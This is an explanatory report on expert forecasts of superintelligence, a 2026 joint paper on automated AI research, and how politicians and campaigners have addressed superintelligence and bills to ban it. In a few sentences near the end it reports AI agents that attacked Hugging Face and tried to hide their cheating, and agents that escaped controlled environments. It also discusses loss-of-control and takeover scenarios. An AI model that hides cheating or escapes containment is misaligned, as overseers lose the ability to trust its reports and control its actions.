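The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing panel of experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, the institute asks for specific, numerical predictions and then measures how accurate they were, which a single survey can't do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the panel's median expert predicts AI will be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. A technology that important could be superintelligence, but it could also be AI as Narayanan and Kapoor imagine it. According to Portfolio, the median expert expects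 much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers agreed that recursive improvement was possible but disagreed about when it might happen. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers see unreleased systems, which is a reason to take them seriously, but they have also staked their careers on rapid progress. Interviews cannot show how much their views come from better information and how much from wishful thinking.

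### How far to trust the numbers

The two columns of dates in the table should be almost the same, but in the 2024 survey the second date is 56 years later than the first. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation too. Slow adoption should not explain the gap, because both questions were about what machines could do, not how soon employers would use them.

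Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large. Perhaps people accept "every task" easily because it is abstract, while "every occupation" makes them think of surgeons and plumbers. A small change of wording should not move a well-considered forecast by half a century, so most respondents probably did not have a date in mind until someone asked for one.

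Low response rates are another problem. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* objects that researchers who are not worried about AI may have ignored the invitation and would have answered differently. The reader acknowledges that AI Impacts took steps to reduce this bias and found no sign of it in the answers to particular questions. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is.

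An undetected difference between those who replied and those who didn't could still skew the result. If half of the 10% who replied expect human-level AI by 2042, but only 30% of the other 90% do, the share among all those invited is 32%. The survey could also understate the share. The leading companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample, so the survey probably includes too few of the people who know the most advanced systems best.

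Survey answers also go out of date quickly. Between December 2024, when researchers answered the latest survey, and September 2026, when AI Impacts published it, Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath test and then declared it saturated. Such events can change forecasts substantially. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were fourteen months apart, and the predicted date for AI to do every task moved twelve years earlier.

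That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and has become earlier in every survey since. If researchers were making full use of what they knew, their estimates should have moved later about as often as earlier. Three moves in the same direction are too few to prove much, but they suggest that researchers have been slow to adjust to new information. Correcting for this by assuming an even earlier date would be risky, since progress could also slow down.

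The Forecasting Research Institute's experts have likewise tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks. In 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put it at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. If either the Navier–Stokes or the Riemann hypothesis proof counts, AI solved one about a year later.

A forecast that gave an event a 30% chance can be reasonable even if the event happens. And if experts underestimated progress in mathematics, that doesn't prove they underestimate progress towards superintelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes the more basic point that no expert has a track record of predicting AGI. Nobody will know whose dates were right until AGI arrives or the dates pass.

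### The joint paper of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers published a paper on the intelligence explosion. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun. OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz also signed it. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that these three signed in a personal capacity.

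In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) are most confident about automation. They write that AI is on track to do most AI research and development within a few years, and that people should take seriously the possibility that it will do all of it in that time. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will be able to complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. They estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

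They are much less sure that this would cause an explosion, which they define as AI compressing years of progress into months or less, but they consider it possible and supported by preliminary evidence. Their main calculation uses estimates of the returns to research, the ratio λ/β in the earlier model, of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if the ratio stayed that high and nothing else slowed research, full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about 18 months.

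The 18-month figure is sensitive to the assumptions. In the earlier model, with λ = 0.7 and software efficiency initially tripling each year, progress becomes ten times as fast after about two and a half years if the ratio is 1.9, and after about seven years if it is 1.2. Both times would be shorter if progress started faster, as it might well with millions of new AI researchers.

Chan and colleagues also consider other possible obstacles. They call the evidence on computing power mixed, much as Cunningham and colleagues do. Some tasks may be hard to automate, but no good data show which ones. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and there is no direct evidence on how much this wait would limit progress. Data may also run short in fields such as biology, so AI might become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it does in general.

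They say that the productivity gains from AI are not yet large enough to trigger an explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching that level. They cite a survey-based estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, which put the loop at a little over half the necessary strength. Companies have reported more automation since then. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) notes that by November Claude was writing more than 90% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. Anthropic also said it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Meeting that definition would not show that the loop can sustain itself.

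The paper mostly reviews evidence that others had already published, so it should not count as independent confirmation. It is better evidence of who now takes the idea seriously. According to 董's *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, Hinton wrote on 3 October that the idea was old, but that many frontier researchers had only recently come to believe it could happen soon. Some of the 22 people who signed it work for companies that benefit when people think AI is powerful. That motive cannot explain why academics with no such employer also signed, or why the 22 asked governments to consider limits on how fast those companies' systems improve.

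People sign a joint paper because they broadly agree with it, so the 22 signatures are no evidence of what most researchers think. LeCun took no part, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. His public statements leave little doubt that he is more sceptical, though his absence alone would not show that he disagreed.

### Not a fringe belief, but no agreed date

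Even a biased survey can help show whether a belief is fringe, because that depends on who holds it. Even if everyone who ignored AI Impacts' invitation thought human-level AI was centuries away, hundreds of published researchers still gave it a substantial chance within a few decades. In the 2023 survey, most of those asked thought vastly better machines would probably follow human-level AI within thirty years. In the Cybernews survey, only four people in 103 said AGI could not be built. Hinton, Bengio and the chief scientist of OpenAI also argue that governments should prepare for an intelligence explosion. They could all be wrong, but nobody can fairly dismiss superintelligence as an idea that serious scientists reject.

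Experts disagree about when superintelligence might arrive. One survey can yield 2042 or 2098 depending on the wording, and a few researchers think superintelligence is already here. A minister would misrepresent experts by saying that they expect it by 2042, or that they expect it only in the distant future. She could accurately say that many experts think it may come within her children's lifetimes, that some expect it within ten years, and that none of them can reliably predict when.

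## What politicians and other public figures have said

Few politicians have spoken that carefully. Most seem never to have mentioned superintelligence in public, and those who have vary widely in how much they commit themselves to. One way to sort their statements is by what each speaker would have to take back if superintelligence turned out to be impossible.

If superintelligent AI turned out to be impossible, a politician who had kept quiet or made a joke would have nothing to take back. Neither would one who had only reported, accurately, that experts were worried. But a politician who had said as their own view that machines could come to outthink people would have been wrong, and one who had proposed a law for that reason would also have asked everyone else to act on the mistake.

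This scale, from silence to legislation, measures public commitment, which may differ from what a person believes. People sometimes joke about what frightens them, and a senator can sponsor a bill mainly because it is popular.

### From jokes to warnings, 2016 to 2024

Barack Obama discussed AI at length with *Wired* in 2016, while he was president. He said he had told his national security team to worry more, for the time being, about people breaking into computer systems than about machines taking over the world. When the conversation turned to machines with general intelligence, he joked that somebody would need to stay close to the power cord. He took other effects of AI seriously, including its effect on jobs, but he took no position on superintelligence. Hillary Clinton, who was running to succeed him that year, later said her staff had dreaded that she would bring up robots on the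 campaign trail.

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the subject harder to avoid. *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) reports that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of AI companies the following year and then referred to the threat of "superintelligent" AI. President Joe Biden described an Oval Office discussion of whether AI could "overtake human thinking and planning". He was reporting other people's worries and did not say whether he shared them.

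Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, came close to raising the subject at a hearing in May 2023. He quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had written years earlier that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. Altman answered the question about jobs. Gary Marcus, who was testifying beside him, pointed out that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not told the senators what was.

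Sunak went further in a speech that October, saying that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, through the kind sometimes called superintelligence. He added that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", and that some experts thought it would never happen. Even so, a serving prime minister had said that it could. A week later, at his AI safety summit, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of catastrophic harm but did not mention superintelligence.

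O'Shaughnessy thought that leaders were already talking about superintelligence too much. By the time he wrote, in September 2023, it had come up in congressional hearings and at the UN Security Council, and he doubted that politicians were equipped to judge claims about it. He complained that both parties had praised Altman for his candour, while Altman's talk of hypothetical future systems let him brush off questions about privacy and copyright. O'Shaughnessy's examples show that some public figures were willing to raise the subject, but the two leaders he cites were speaking after meetings about AI, and Biden, at least, was repeating what he had heard.

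In 2024, public figures still usually reported other people's views on superintelligence instead of stating their own. Donald Trump, then out of office, said on a podcast in June that some people say AI "takes over the human race". Blumenthal was an exception because he spoke for himself. He opened a hearing in September by saying that the idea of machines as smart as human beings was "very far from science fiction", although he was referring to AGI and not superintelligence.

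### Congress in 2025

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. By the summer, though, more members of Congress were speaking about the danger. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a companion page to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects remarks that politicians of both parties made in those months.

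The remarks vary a good deal in strength. Representative Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asserted that artificial superintelligence is "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, reported the concerns of others, telling an interviewer that "very, very knowledgeable people" worried that human beings would lose control of the technology. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, opposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, refusing to vote for "skynet and the rise of the machines". Skynet is the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. Her remark reflects her view of states' rights, but it is unclear whether she expected anyone to build such a system.

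Campaigners chose these remarks to show that officials were starting to take the issue seriously. The collection proves that such statements exist, but it cannot show how common they were because there is no record of which members said nothing.

On 29 September 2025, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate. It would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills, lists helping Congress evaluate the risks of artificial superintelligence among the programme's duties. A senator could vote for that while doubting that superintelligence is possible, because an evaluation might find nothing to worry about. Still, the bill would have the government spend money on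 the question, two years after Blumenthal had turned discussion of the same subject to jobs.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. The preamble described superintelligence as AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which is roughly Bostrom's definition.

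More than 100,000 people have signed, including Hinton, Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, points to the range of political figures among the signatories, who include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

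All three had left government by the time they signed. President Trump, Vice President Vance and Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, did not sign. The Statement therefore shows that former officials from opposing camps were willing to demand a ban, the far end of the scale, but it shows much less about people in power. Signing is also easier than writing a bill, because signatories do not have to say how inspectors would recognise a superintelligence or who should go to prison for building one.

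### Counting the politicians

By mid-2026 about 40 of the 535 members of Congress, or 7%, had publicly discussed AGI or a loss of human control over AI. In early 2023 only a handful had. The AI Policy Network, which lobbies Congress about advanced AI, keeps the tracker behind this count. Growth from five members to 40 would be three doublings in more than three years, or about one a year. Some campaigners say the number doubles roughly every five and a half months, but that can be true only of a recent part of the period.

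A member of Congress can discuss losing control of AI in public without agreeing that it is a real risk, for example by telling a witness that the fear is silly. One campaigner estimated that only about three members had gone much further than talking. The most likely three are Hawley, Blumenthal and Sanders.

In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI counts more than 110 lawmakers as supporters, some from Westminster and others from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The campaign statement they back reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and itself asserts that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. It asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, not a ban.

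In a later letter, in September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers went further and urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a law against developing superintelligence and to seek an international agreement, according to an opinion piece in The Jakarta Post. They made up about 5% of the members of the two houses. Miotti, who founded and runs ControlAI, says the letter came three days after Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had resigned from Anthropic, warned publicly that the people building superintelligence believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Anyone can check the count against the names on the public letter, but campaigners were involved, so the signatories may not be representative of Parliament.

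Campaigners searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI governance and found that about 7% raised something like a loss of control, while fewer than 1% discussed it as a threat to humanity's survival. Most of the submissions came from organisations rather than politicians, but the submitters were free to raise whatever they chose.

### A quiet meeting in April

On 16 April 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, describes how the conversation turned to existential risk. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel felt that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told the members he did not think AI would kill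 them, but said the government should seriously fund research into making it safe.

Crane's question committed him to less than an assertion would have. He may have been sincerely frightened, or he may have wanted the witnesses to say something reassuring on the record. Maxwell Frost, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, imagined Congress failing to act and finding the house on fire ten years later. Dave Min, a California Democrat, feared "a revolution on our hands". Both fears could come true without machines becoming cleverer than people; mass unemployment, for example, could start a revolution.

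Other members raised ordinary problems, including AI-generated pornography that uses real people's likenesses and civil servants putting sensitive data into chatbots. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek* and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, talked about AI's demand for energy and its use in the war with Iran. Five months later she helped introduce a bill to ban superintelligence.

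### Bills to ban superintelligence

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 that would ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to seek an international ban. Miotti calls it the world's first such bill and says it has support from several parties. He also calls it "ControlAI's UK bill", so the same group drafted the bill and campaigned for the letter supporting it. Outside groups often draft bills for backbenchers, who have few staff to do it, but the shared origin means the bill and the letter are not independent signs of concern.

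Sanders had already introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate in March. It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The bill opens by citing warnings from Hinton, Bengio and the heads of AI companies, and its case for legislation relies largely on such statements by others.

On 3 September, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced a more direct bill in a release titled *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. Sanders introduced it in the Senate that day as S. 5493, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day.

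The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence between the announcement and the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. Read literally, that includes AGI, and a prosecutor might have argued that it included some chatbots already on sale. Under the definition in the 23 September release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system must exceed human performance across "most domains".

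Even the narrower wording covers much more than Bostrom's definition, since the bill would ban a machine only slightly better than people in just over half of all domains. It would also ban any AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. A system that excelled only at designing viruses might qualify. This makes sense for lawmakers who care more about danger than intelligence, but "superintelligence" in the bill's title may not mean what philosophers mean by it.

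The bill would also restrict existing kinds of AI. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the bill would pause work on systems that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 in 2022 took about twice that many. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy any they had not already released.

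The bill would also ban what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include an AI's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had tried to hide their cheating. A strict regulator might therefore decide that models with a banned characteristic already exist.

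Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. The sponsors compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could lose their permission to operate. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the new department could order a company to disable a dangerous system or disconnect it from the internet.

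People could support a ban on superintelligence without thinking it is near. Many countries have banned human cloning, though no scientist has credibly done it. But pausing today's most advanced models would have immediate drawbacks, which are hard to justify without thinking either that superintelligence might come soon or that current systems are already too dangerous. Sanders and Casar appear to think both.

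Sanders also made the case himself, though a year earlier he had only passed on what knowledgeable people had told him. In the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), he asked whether people really wanted a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control" once it became smarter than they are, and said he did not think they did. When reporters raised the charge of alarmism, he replied that he would rather be called an alarmist than a father or grandfather "asleep at the wheel", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

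The bill went to a committee in each chamber and was still there in early November. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Some sympathetic groups have also been reluctant to support it. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit "for taking superintelligence seriously" but that he favoured a more measured approach. Ansari said after the midterm elections that a ban and a pause should be at the top of the Democratic agenda on the first day of the new Congress.

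### Presidents, vice presidents and prime ministers

President Trump now uses the word "superintelligence" more than any other head of government. "We will only encourage superintelligence," he told the UN General Assembly in September 2026, the day before Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill. He promised not to stifle something that would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. But he was using the word as his new name for all AI, so the speech doesn't commit him to any view about machines that far outthink the best human minds. His 2024 remark about people who say that AI takes over was more informative, even though he was only reporting what they say.

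Vance has sounded different since Paris. Miotti quotes him as telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". The remark is half joking, and the "if" lets him warn the companies without saying that any of them could succeed. Miotti, who wants an American ban, quotes Vance to show that support for one is growing, but Vance might have said the same thing even if he thought nobody could build such a thing.

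There is less evidence of Burnham's views, and it is weak. HeadTopics' *PM Andy Burnham Lacks AI Urgency Amid Warnings of Recursive Self-Improvement Risks*, an automated summary of a critical *Daily Mail* article, says he admitted that he needed persuading to include an AI minister in his cabinet. If this is accurate, it suggests that AI was not among his priorities when he chose his ministers. It does not show whether he thinks superintelligence is possible, since a prime minister could take the idea seriously and still prefer to leave AI to the business or science department.

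### Alexandr Wang's essay

Company heads have generally been more willing than politicians to talk about superintelligence. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote the line that Blumenthal later read out. Even by comparison, the essay that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted on 22 November 2026, two days after Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, was unusually blunt. "Superintelligence is arriving," he wrote, adding that how humanity acts over the next year would greatly affect the world it ends up in. Common Dreams quotes much of the essay.

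Wang used the word superintelligence to mean AI that would vastly outperform the best humans and contribute more than anyone else to progress in nearly every field, not Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence". He warned that people might lose control of a system "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field", or of AI that improved itself without limits. He also urged the industry to question the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, which is in tension with his opening sentence.

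Wang asserted more than almost any politician has, but he proposed no law. He wrote that a good outcome probably required the whole industry to take "meaningfully different actions" from its default path. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or stop, or that the government should make it do so. Wang runs a laboratory with superintelligence in its name, so he also has a commercial reason to say that it is coming. His warning that people could lose control of it is harder to explain as marketing, though some critics suspect that talk of danger makes a product sound powerful.

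The replies covered most of the scale. Ansari repeated her call for a ban and said it could not wait until 2027. Sanders, who had by then sponsored two bills, went back to reporting the views of experts, and asked whether people shouldn't do everything in their power if some of the world's leading scientists were concerned. Politicians evidently keep citing experts even after they are willing to speak for themselves. Jon Favreau, formerly Obama's chief speechwriter and now a podcast host, called Wang's post insane. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein was as certain as Wang but took the opposite view: "There is no risk superintelligence is coming." She thinks the danger comes from the people who control the technology.

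### Who speaks and who does not

Until about 2025, politicians who mentioned superintelligence mostly joked about it or reported what others believed. Sunak was the main exception among heads of government. Since then, the strongest statements have come from legislators, who can propose a ban without being responsible for governing. Britain has gone further than America in that dozens of its lawmakers have asked for a ban in a single letter, but neither government has adopted the idea.

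American politicians do not divide neatly by party over AI. The ban's sponsors come from the left and a Republican president opposes restrictions, but Hawley sponsored the earlier bill with Blumenthal, and Sanders and Bannon attended the same AI conference a week before the ban's launch. In September ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills because AI agents had escaped from controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Members could sign that request without having an opinion about superintelligence.

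The same is true of many people who may run for president in 2028. That month, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered officials to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies. Politicians can take AI seriously in either of these ways without mentioning superintelligence. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) quotes Sanders as saying that candidates have "got to start talking about it now", which suggests that they weren't yet doing so.

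## Why public figures hold back

Public figures who never mention superintelligence may have different reasons. A politician may fear looking foolish, may never have thought about the subject, or may have decided that nobody will build such a machine. Others could lose something by raising it, such as investment or a lead over a rival country. Some critics of the AI industry refuse on principle to treat superintelligence as a serious prospect because they think talking about it helps AI companies and draws attention away from people AI already harms.

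These reasons are hard to tell apart from the outside, but they differ in what the person would say in private and in what would get them to speak publicly.

| Reason for silence | What the person would say in private | What would get them to speak |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of ridicule | It could happen | Seeing others speak without being mocked |
| Lack of information | They have no view | A good briefing |
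| Honest disbelief | It won't happen, or not for a very long time | New evidence about AI |
| Interest | Could be anything | A change in what they stand to gain or lose |
| Principle | Talking about it does harm | Evidence that it does no harm |

One person can have several of these reasons. A minister may know nothing about superintelligence because her advisers thought it too embarrassing to put in her briefing papers.

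### Fear of ridicule

Hillary Clinton gave the best-known account of this fear in *What Happened*, her 2017 memoir of her presidential campaign. She wrote that she came home from each visit to Silicon Valley more alarmed about AI. Her staff "lived in fear" that she would bring up the rise of the robots at a town hall in Iowa, she wrote, adding that maybe she should have.

The passage is valuable because politicians rarely admit what their advisers hoped they wouldn't say, but it leaves many questions unanswered. Manning notes in *Hillary Clinton Says She Should Have Addressed 'Rise of the Robots'* that the book also discusses self-driving cars putting truckers out of work, and an estimate that automation could leave a third of American men aged 25 to 54 jobless by 2050. Clinton's concern about "robots" may therefore have been partly about jobs. She doesn't say that her staff's fear stopped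 her, or that she thought superintelligence was possible. She was also writing after she had lost, when the admission carried little political risk.

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for saying in public something other than what one privately believes, because of social pressure. He set out the idea in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), and the blog essay *The Sincerity Trap* applies it to people who work in AI. The essay points out that a message can pass through dozens of people who each soften it a little for the next listener. The final version may be badly misleading, even though nobody lied.

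If enough people do this, the result can be pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view but each wrongly thinks the others reject it. Climate policy is a well-measured example. Gregg Sparkman and colleagues found in 2022 that between 66% and 80% of Americans supported various major climate policies, but that Americans on average guessed the figure was around 40%, which would have put supporters in the minority.

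In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. Three quarters of those who were alone reported it, but only one in ten did when they were with two actors who ignored the smoke. People saw that their neighbours were calm and concluded that there was nothing to worry about. Longterm Wiki's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* summarises an essay in which Yudkowsky applies this psychology to AI. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to get up and leave, and he argues that AGI would have no equivalent.

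A small difference in how cautious people are can decide whether a widely held view becomes public. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in 1978 with an example about riots that also applies to a legislature. Suppose that ten legislators all privately think superintelligence is a real possibility. One will say so regardless, another will speak once one colleague has, another once two have, and so on up to the most cautious, who waits for nine. All ten soon speak. But suppose the legislator who was waiting for one colleague waits for two instead. Then the first legislator speaks and nobody follows. An observer would count ten believers in the first case and one in the second, even though the legislators' private beliefs are the same in both.

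Pluralistic ignorance may have led some British MPs and staff to misjudge their colleagues' willingness to sign a statement about AI risk. Leticia García Martínez briefs parliamentarians for ControlAI and asks them to support its campaign statement, which mentions the risk of extinction from AI. She writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the staff and MPs who first saw the statement all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed it.

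The way support grew also fits this explanation. The first few signatures were the hardest to get, and García Martínez thinks early supporters saw more risk in taking a stance. The number of supporters then rose steadily with each briefing until 40 or 50 had signed. After that, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and the campaign spread with less effort. But news spreads in much the same way when nobody is afraid, because more people pass it on. García Martínez also mentions other causes, including emails from constituents, sexualised deepfakes and the visible progress of AI.

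Evidence from Washington, however, suggests that fear of ridicule was not widespread among congressional staff. Akash and hath's *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, an online dialogue, describes the 50 to 70 meetings that Akash Wasil held with staff in May and June 2023, while working with the Center for AI Safety. He had expected people to laugh at talk of extinction as science fiction, but most had no firm view and were eager to learn, and some told him they were already worried about AIs like Skynet. Wasil warns that congressional staff are supposed to be kind to visitors. Still, he met few people who were nervous about the subject, and he should have met more if many had feared ridicule.

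### Scientists and the disrepute of AGI

Ridicule probably had more effect on scientists, whose jobs and grants depend on their colleagues' opinion of them. AI's founders had promised too much. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1973 a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led Britain's research council to sharply cut its AI funding, and another collapse followed in the late 1980s. Many researchers concluded that grand predictions were bad for the field and worked on narrow problems instead.

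For decades after that, an interest in AGI could damage a researcher's reputation. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, has said that talking about it in the early 2000s put you on the "lunatic fringe". Critics have called people who worry about superintelligent AI "paranoid", "crypto-religious" and believers in a "nerd Apocalypse", according to a list collected by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. He also reports that some senior researchers raised concerns about a paper on deliberately malicious AI because they feared it would hurt the field's funding. His list of insults probably makes the field sound more hostile than it was from day to day, because it draws on many writers over several years and he is one of their targets.

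A taboo can exist because most people sincerely think an idea is bad. In 2009 a panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence expressed overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion. Programs at the time could not reliably tell cats from dogs in photographs, so the panel's members could have reached that conclusion sincerely. But the taboo may have discouraged people from checking whether the conclusion was still right.

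Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 and said he had done so to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. His employer's interests had clearly made him hold back, even if Google never asked him to. But he also said that until recently he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. For most of his career, he was quiet about superintelligence because he did not expect it soon. His departure is often cited as proof that scientists were hiding their fears, but he seems to have hidden his for a few months at most before resigning.

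### Lack of information

Many politicians have never heard the case for superintelligence. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) estimates that 80–85% of the British parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, and had mostly used chatbots for simple jobs such as help with a speech. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems, and some peers have none. Most of the offices she visited had nobody with time to look into the subject. Several MPs told her that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

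If ignorance is the main reason for silence, briefings should lead more lawmakers to speak up. About one in three of the lawmakers she met in this first group later supported the campaign publicly. Their signatures are better evidence than polite thanks, because a politician may have to defend a public position. But the lawmakers who accepted the meeting were probably more open to the idea than those who ignored the invitation, and nobody knows how many would have spoken up without the briefing.

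By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, including those to the first group. Of these, 126 were to parliamentarians in person and the rest were to staff alone. A third of 126 is 42, well short of the 100 or more who had signed by then. Either far more than a third of the parliamentarians she briefed eventually signed, or many supporters came through colleagues and constituents, in which case the briefings may have influenced many people who did not attend.

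The head of CeSIA, a French think tank on AI safety, thinks this ignorance extends to the world's most influential policymakers. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, he estimates that most of the top 100 to 1,000 have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. He also thinks at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums didn't know that serious people consider it a big problem. The second estimate is more useful because he has spoken to the people it covers. He hasn't spoken to most of the people in the first group, so that estimate is little more than a guess.

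These witnesses are all advocates. García Martínez works for a group that wants a ban on superintelligence, Wasil was promoting ideas for licensing AI companies, and the head of CeSIA says readers should discount his claims because his think tank does the kind of work he recommends. If politicians are silent because they lack information, the solution is to fund more briefings, which would benefit the people who give them. However, the witnesses' accounts agree in detail and include points that don't serve their interests.

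Informing people often changes nothing. Wasil met staff who seemed genuinely concerned about extinction but had no intention of working on it, and were glad that somebody else was. Only about a tenth of offices were considering a leading role in legislation, and of everyone he met, he counted about four people who both cared a lot and could help to move a bill. A parliamentarian once interrupted García Martínez's explanation to ask what he or she could do about it. A legislator with many other priorities may believe everything in a briefing and still not mention it again.

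Even a very good briefing may not change someone's beliefs much. CeSIA's head cites a study of ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the best-tested methods of persuasion. The conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of public opinion past only about 3% of the population. He concludes that politicians need to hear the same thing many times from different people.

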